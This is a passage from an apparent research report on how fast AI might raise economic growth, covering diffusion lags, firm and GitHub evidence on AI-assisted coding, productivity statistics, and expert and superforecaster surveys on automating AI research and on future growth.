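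Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the delay was about four years shorter for technologies invented a decade later.

But an adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, not how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been adopting new technologies sooner, narrowing the gap with rich countries, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. Electricity reached American factories in the 1880s but didn't transform them until the 1920s, so the adoption date alone misses most of the delay.

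Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. This fits the trend towards shorter lags, but it is partly because people could open a chatbot on a phone they already owned, while early users of personal computers had to buy the machine first. Robots, like personal computers, would have to be made and sold one at a time.

### AI as a normal technology

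The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly, which will limit how fast it spreads.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, the first use of those products, and the deeper changes in how organisations work. A better model directly speeds up only the progress in methods. Turning it into a dependable product can take far longer, as with self-driving cars, because developers have to find rare failures under real conditions without letting the product harm people. One of the paper's examples is a sepsis prediction tool that American hospitals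 had widely adopted. Independent researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

Much of the knowledge a job requires is also unwritten, so an AI system would have to acquire it on the job. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, insurers and customers to require human control, and they think people will spend a growing share of their work supervising AI. They accept that AI can spread quickly where the consequences are minor.

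This argument is strongest for medicine, transport and other fields where someone has to answer for mistakes. It is weaker for AI research, where the companies that develop the models also decide how to use them. Anthropic could hand most of its coding to Claude without waiting for regulators or customers. Human review then became a bottleneck, though, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Workers instead of tools

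Binder replies that AI able to do whole jobs would spread more like skilled labourers arriving in the economy than like cars or trains. Cars were of limited use until people had built roads and filling stations. A company can hire an accountant without new infrastructure because it already has ways to explain the work and check the results. Hanson adds that a company could train one machine worker thoroughly and then copy it, whereas every human worker needs years of education.

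Large inflows of skilled people offer a rough test of the comparison. Between 1990 and 1994, immigration, mostly from the former Soviet Union, raised Israel's population by about 12%. Many of the immigrants were engineers, scientists or doctors. Most found work within a few years, but many at first took jobs far below their training because they lacked Hebrew, local licences or contacts. An economy can absorb many skilled workers much faster than it can rebuild its factories, but it takes longer to make full use of their skills. AI workers would know the language but could still lack licences and employers' trust.

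The reply also depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder says today's systems are not close to doing everything a person can do, and that he has failed to automate his own job. Until that changes, companies have to decide which tasks to give to AI, check its work and reorganise around its weaknesses, the kind of adjustment that delayed the gains from electricity.

Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could design a better factory, write the software, train the staff and answer their questions at any hour. That would shorten the part of the delay that comes from working out how to use a technology. It would do less to shorten delays caused by buildings and machines that are still profitable, or by managers and regulators who don't want to hand over control. Past adoption lags are therefore a good guide as long as AI remains a tool, but only a loose upper limit on how long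 adoption will take if AI can manage its own introduction. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) similarly finds that technologies such as electricity changed societies gradually and unevenly, but thinks AI could be an exception.

Companies reluctant to adopt AI might not delay the change for long if new companies could grow without them. Farming, for example, spread partly because farmers multiplied faster than hunters. Suppose a highly automated part of the economy doubles every two years while the rest grows at 2% a year. When the automated part makes up 1% of output, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. About seven years later it makes up 10% and adds about 4 points, even if no established company has changed how it works. But new companies need customers, permits and equipment to grow this way, and established organisations control much of the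 access to these in fields such as health care and electricity. An early sign that AI was spreading this way would be young companies with very few employees taking market share from large ones, especially in industries that make physical goods.

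## What firms and national statistics show so far

Companies have used generative AI since late 2022, long enough for some effects to appear in what they sell and in national statistics. So far, the gains on individual tasks have shrunk at nearly every stage from there to the whole economy. Programmers who use AI write several times as much code but release only somewhat more software, and nine in ten executives report no effect on their company's productivity.

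### From code to releases

Software is the easiest product to follow through every stage, because sites such as GitHub, where programmers store their work, record each change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub users between 2022 and 2026. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

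| What programmers produce | Output with AI, relative to without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The first row exaggerates the drop, because AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function. A release may also contain more than it used to. But the gain still falls from 150% for pull requests to 30% for releases.

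Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the programmer raised them by a further 20%. The combined increase of about 32% is roughly the whole effect on releases. Agents that work alone have therefore added code but apparently very few releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing launches. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy. With that elasticity, if the two inputs start out equally important, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%. However, Demirer and colleagues obtained the 0.25 by fitting their model to the drop, so it measures how much human work limits output if that work caused the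 drop, but doesn't prove that it did.

The gain shrinks again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply at Apple and Chrome and more mildly at Google, with little change at SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. These apps may be poor, or good apps may need longer to find an audience. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

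The same kind of gap exists at Anthropic. Its engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, but METR's estimates imply that AI made the company's models improve only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Human review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

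Some of that rise could have happened without AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average the effect over all months since adoption, gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but its true size remains uncertain.

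The gain grew with use. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. This could explain why some short trials find so little gain, though the most productive programmers may have used AI more. The gain was also much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those begun before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, was also on large, old projects.

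The programmers do not seem to have inflated their pull request counts, though this is easy to do once the count becomes a target. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, and the extra ones contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues could not measure how valuable the added code was.

Human review then became the limit. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

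The company therefore got past the bottleneck partly by checking less. Programmers did not undo changes more often, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes, but these measures would miss faults that take months to appear. Whether human review limits output depends partly on how many errors a company will accept. A software company can fix a mistake the next day, but a hospital or a chip plant often can't.

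The company had many new projects and put no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, partly because the company stopped using Cursor. Pull requests per programmer rose only 1.7-fold over those months.

### What executives report

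*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whole companies. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks. The executives are not paid to respond, and those in the panels have a good record of forecasting their companies' sales and employment.

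About 69% of the firms used some form of AI. But 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average effect on productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee, was a gain of 0.29% over the three years. Among British industries, information and communications had the largest gain, at 0.8%.

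Executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, on average raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3%. But 60% of all executives expect no effect on productivity.

The survey is poor at detecting very large gains. Executives chose from five ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. A firm that doubled its productivity would count the same as one that gained 6%. About 12% of executives expect a gain above 5%. If those firms each gained 50%, the average would be about 6.5%, not 1.4%. The survey also omits companies that don't exist yet, which could matter if new firms with few employees bring most of the change.

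In a separate survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly through subscriptions to AI services. The typical firm had bought little new equipment. That could mean AI needs less investment than electricity did, or that most firms have not yet begun the deeper reorganisation. Baslandze and colleagues find a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, and think the gains have probably not yet had time to appear in revenue.

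*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, an earlier version of that study, reports gains in labour productivity, largest in finance and highly skilled services. It links these gains to higher revenue per combined unit of labour and capital. A company can raise that figure by winning customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to national output. Gains at the firms that use AI may therefore overstate the gain to the economy.

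### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues report that the share in the US Census Bureau's regular business survey was 5% in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025. In their own survey, the figure for American firms was 78%. That survey gave firms a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing. The two surveys also covered firms of different sizes, with many very small businesses in the Census survey.

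Part of the rise in the Census figure comes from a change in the survey question. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, but in late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. A company that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months under the new wording. At that rate, six points a year, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031, although adoption of new technologies is rarely so steady.

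Wider use of AI has not yet raised the share of firms that report an effect on profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consultancy McKinsey published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

### Factories that adopted AI early

Factories were using AI before chatbots existed, for tasks such as spotting defects with cameras or predicting demand. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with records on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. They built an index of how much AI each plant used and compared it with the plant's total factor productivity, adjusting for differences such as size and use of other digital technology.

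Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in the AI-use index, roughly the difference between a typical plant and a fairly heavy user, was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. This is surprising because plants choose whether to adopt AI, and those with the most to gain would normally adopt it first.

McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that uses only the differences in adoption caused by an outside factor, in this case whether a lack of AI skills had held the plant back. The estimated loss then grew to about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants close to the line between adopting and not adopting, and the researchers do not think it describes technically advanced plants.

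The loss reflects real disruption as well as the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Most of the loss was at older plants, and about half of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well.

Younger plants did much better, especially start-ups that aimed to grow. Among them, a rise of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with labour productivity growth about 2% higher from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These gains apply only to businesses that survived. McElheran and colleagues don't know when each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the losses lasted.

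A newer paper by the same team, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also covers 2021. It found that 22.8% of plants in a survey of about 28,500 used any AI, and the share was far lower when weighted by how intensively they used it. None of this evidence covers the language models or robots of the past few years. It gives some support to the idea that new companies could bring about industrial change faster than old ones can reorganise, but a gain of 2% over four years is far from an industrial explosion.

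### National productivity

The table gives yearly growth in American labour productivity, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau measures output differently in the two sectors, so the trend within each row is more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Sector | Long-term average | End of 2007 to end of 2019 | End of 2019 to mid-2026 | Year to mid-2026 |
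|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 2.1% (since 1947) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Manufacturing | 2.1% (since 1987) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

US business productivity growth has recovered to its long-term average after a weak decade. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, and productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

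Manufacturing matters most for the claim about physical output, and it has hardly improved. Its productivity grew at a yearly rate of 0.3% in the third quarter. Its output has grown by only 0.2% a year since the end of 2019, and at that pace would take about 350 years to double. In the year to mid-2026, productivity rose 2.5% in durable goods, which include machinery, computers and electrical equipment, but fell slightly in nondurable goods such as food and chemicals.

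Labour productivity also rises when companies add equipment or run their plants closer to capacity. Total factor productivity accounts for the added equipment, but the Bureau calculates it only once a year, so it gives less information about the effects of the latest AI models.

The share of output that goes to workers may be a more specific sign of automation. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose 17.8% in the year to mid-2026, so higher profit margins may explain much of the recent fall. Output per hour also isn't rising unusually fast, as it should be if machines were replacing workers on a large scale.

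### How much of the growth comes from AI

A rough comparison of national figures with executives' reports suggests that AI explains about a twelfth of the recent pick-up in US productivity growth. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the pick-up to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year, 1.2 percentage points above the rate of the previous business cycle. Over almost the same period, executives credited AI with a total gain of 0.29%, or about 0.1 points a year.

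The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. Growth picked up only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and a year later 5% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Executives may have missed some gains, such as those from employees spending the time they saved on better work. But even if the true effect were three times what they reported, it would explain only a quarter of the pick-up.

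AI's effect is still smaller than the ordinary errors in the statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate of 1.4% and later raised this to 2.1%. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. If AI met American executives' expectations, it would add about 0.75 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be a large change by the standards of the past few decades, but it could take several years to distinguish from normal variation.

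Economists have also estimated AI's effect from the tasks it can do. The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or assist, weighted by their value (about 4.6%), by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14%).

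The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024. Acemoglu used the savings measured in early chatbot experiments and assumed that AI would stay about that capable for a decade, so his estimate is now mainly of historical interest. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same method would give a gain of 25%. A year before Acemoglu, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, about 16% in total. The national figures so far are nearer to Acemoglu's estimate, but the ten years have barely begun.

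### Before full automation

All these data describe people using AI as a tool, while the forecasts of a sharp break concern AI that does the whole job. Small gains now do not rule out large ones later, because weak links, the tasks AI cannot yet do, can limit total output until they too are automated.

Suppose a product takes ten steps of equal length, and a company makes one of them instantaneous each year. Output doubles after five years and reaches ten times its original level after nine. Annual growth rises from 11% in the first year to 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth, although the company automates at a constant pace. A statistician would see growth climbing for several years before the largest jump. But if a new model could do the last four steps all at once, output would go from 2.5 times its original level to whatever the machines could supply, with much less warning.

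The company that He and colleagues studied has begun to automate a second step, code review, and automated tools now review more of its code than people do. If such automation works, the gap between code and releases should narrow in other companies too. That narrowing would appear before a rise in national productivity. But programming is unusually easy to check, and gains there may be what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow.

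National statistics are also too coarse to test whether AI research itself is speeding up. If an industry makes up 0.3% of the economy, its output has to rise by a third in one year to add 0.1 percentage points to national growth. Better research adds nothing to these figures until it leads to something people buy.

Plant-level evidence takes even longer to appear. The latest detailed figures on AI in American factories, published by McElheran and colleagues in 2026, are for 2021. If physical output doubled every year, a study with the same five-year delay would describe an economy 1/32 the size of the one at the time of publication.

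## What experts expect

Results from expert surveys seem to vary widely on how close a sharp change is, largely because the questions differ. A forecaster can expect machines to take over AI research within three years and still expect the economy to grow at 3% a year.

### Forecasts about AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people.

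Only two of the 25 experts clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas.

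Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while university researchers more often expected major obstacles. Company staff have reason for optimism because they have seen earlier objections fail firsthand, but their employers also attract believers and need to impress investors. University researchers work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one doctoral student said that raising such ideas there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

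Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, so the counts don't show how common each view is in the field. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

METR (2025) ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, or three times as fast. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

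METR then asked participants to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Under this assumption, the two groups nearly agreed about AI progress. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the physical world. METR also asked them how likely extreme events were, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI. There were so few participants that one or two different people could have changed the medians considerably.

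Some individuals give much higher probabilities. Jack Clark sees at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. He says in Import AI that he came to this view reluctantly, based on public evidence. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because the field advances mostly through methodical engineering. He expects the first demonstration to involve a model well behind the best ones, since those cost far more to train.

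Clark's event is easier to reach than METR's, because an AI system might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, especially if computing power were scarce. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark gains if investors and customers believe that AI is advancing quickly, but he sees work that outsiders can't.

The best-known forecast with specific dates is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the coding in AI research in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on governance at OpenAI and has campaigned for more openness from AI companies. The project doesn't sell AI, but its influence depends partly on people taking rapid change seriously.

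The forecasts behind the scenario are much less certain than its storyline. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do a leading company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of 2027 from a model based on time horizons, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. After he revised the model a month later, the median was 2029 and the range was 2026 to 2052.

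### Forecasts of human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel when most members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To qualify, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

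The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a 50% chance that it would come by 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

These dates are compatible with Clark's because his forecast concerns only AI research, while the panel's definition also covers law, medicine, teaching and management. Neither forecast requires robots that can do physical work.

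The wording of a question can by itself move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, even though machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation.

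### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that bears most directly on growth. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on it.

They forecast American economic growth first using their own expectations about AI, then under scenarios of slow, moderate and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It works as cheaply and reliably as people do, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth in output.

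| Group | 2025–2029, own expectations | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, own expectations | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

At 3.5% growth a year, output doubles in about 20 years, and at 5.3% it doubles in about 13. No group's median forecast is near the 20% or 30% a year that would count as an economic explosion. Economists also expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 1% in 2025. That would be a large improvement in technology but well short of a sharp break.

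There is considerable uncertainty around the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid scenario and found about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s, a rate that would double output in less than nine years.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the economists agreed that faster scientific research had the most potential to raise growth. Participants whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth often expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else.

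The forecasts for the rapid scenario are hard to reconcile with Binder's calculations, in which output doubles within about five years once machines can do all the physical work. Forecasters expect growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, 15 to 20 years after the machines in the scenario appear. Growth that slow would require adoption to take decades, or people to remain essential for many tasks.

Some participants may also have imagined weaker machines than the scenario describes. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from it mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. The survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled answers towards past rates. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The results are therefore better evidence of economists'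 doubts about an explosion than of what would happen if capable robots became cheap.

A later wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar forecast for growth and a more dramatic one for medicine. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under rapid AI progress, panel members expect growth to double in advanced economies and life expectancy to rise by ten years. Doubled growth in those economies would still be only a few percent a year. These forecasters evidently think research in some fields could accelerate a great deal without output doing the same.

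### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Forecasts by individuals vary much more than the survey medians. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI-focused investment fund, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). He gives no probability for this. Acemoglu's estimates of AI's boost to output are at the other extreme, with a midpoint of 1.25% in total over ten years.

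*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions of how AI will affect growth. In one, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek forecast that AI will add 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about the economic effects of capable AI.

Karger and colleagues tested this on the economists in their study and reached the opposite conclusion. About 84% of the spread in growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty about the future, and 16% came from differences between economists. Nearly all of that 16% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3% of the total spread.

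Both findings could be right, because they describe different people. Cunningham's collection includes forecasters who expect AI far more capable than the rapid scenario describes, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not capture such views. The scenarios Karger and colleagues use are also broad, so two economists who both assume rapid progress might have quite different AI systems in mind. Their disagreement about AI would then look like one about economics.

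Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%. That estimate assumes that someone develops AI able to replace human labour broadly, which Erdil expects to take decades. Investors in a company that automates work would welcome the growth estimate more than the long timeline.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

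At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, began a survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 participants mostly found it through the site's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The first five rows of the table are tests of AI skill.

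| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
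| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Even this unusually confident group forecast only about half the actual revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, growth at the top of the range many participants mentioned would have brought revenue to only $19 billion. Fast-growing revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, though $30 billion is about a thousandth of American output.

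More conventional experts have underestimated test scores by larger margins. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had between them already solved three. But the institute had found similar underestimates on three other tests.

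In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the year-end forecast.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Measured progress ran at about two thirds of the predicted pace, according to the project's own review, though that is still fast. By the project's account, an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 held up well.

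These errors are weak grounds for moving the experts' dates earlier and the scenario's later, because they concern test scores and revenue over a year or two, while the dispute is about what happens after AI reaches high scores. Lifland's and Erdil's forecasts differ by decades partly because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to human-level AI than Lifland does. In the 2025 survey, people who expected such AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts.

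The superforecasters' reputation is a similarly limited guide here, because they earned it mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. The frequency of past events is useful for such questions, but forecasters disagree about which past to use for a break in growth. A break looks very unlikely based on more than a century of American growth near 2% a year, but possible based on the two earlier changes of growth mode that Hanson identifies.

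METR's question will have an answer by the end of 2028, and the first of the economists' growth forecasts can be checked in 2030. Their most important forecast for this report, growth of only 3% or 4%, assumes that AI reaches the level of the rapid scenario. If it hasn't by 2030, that forecast can't be tested.
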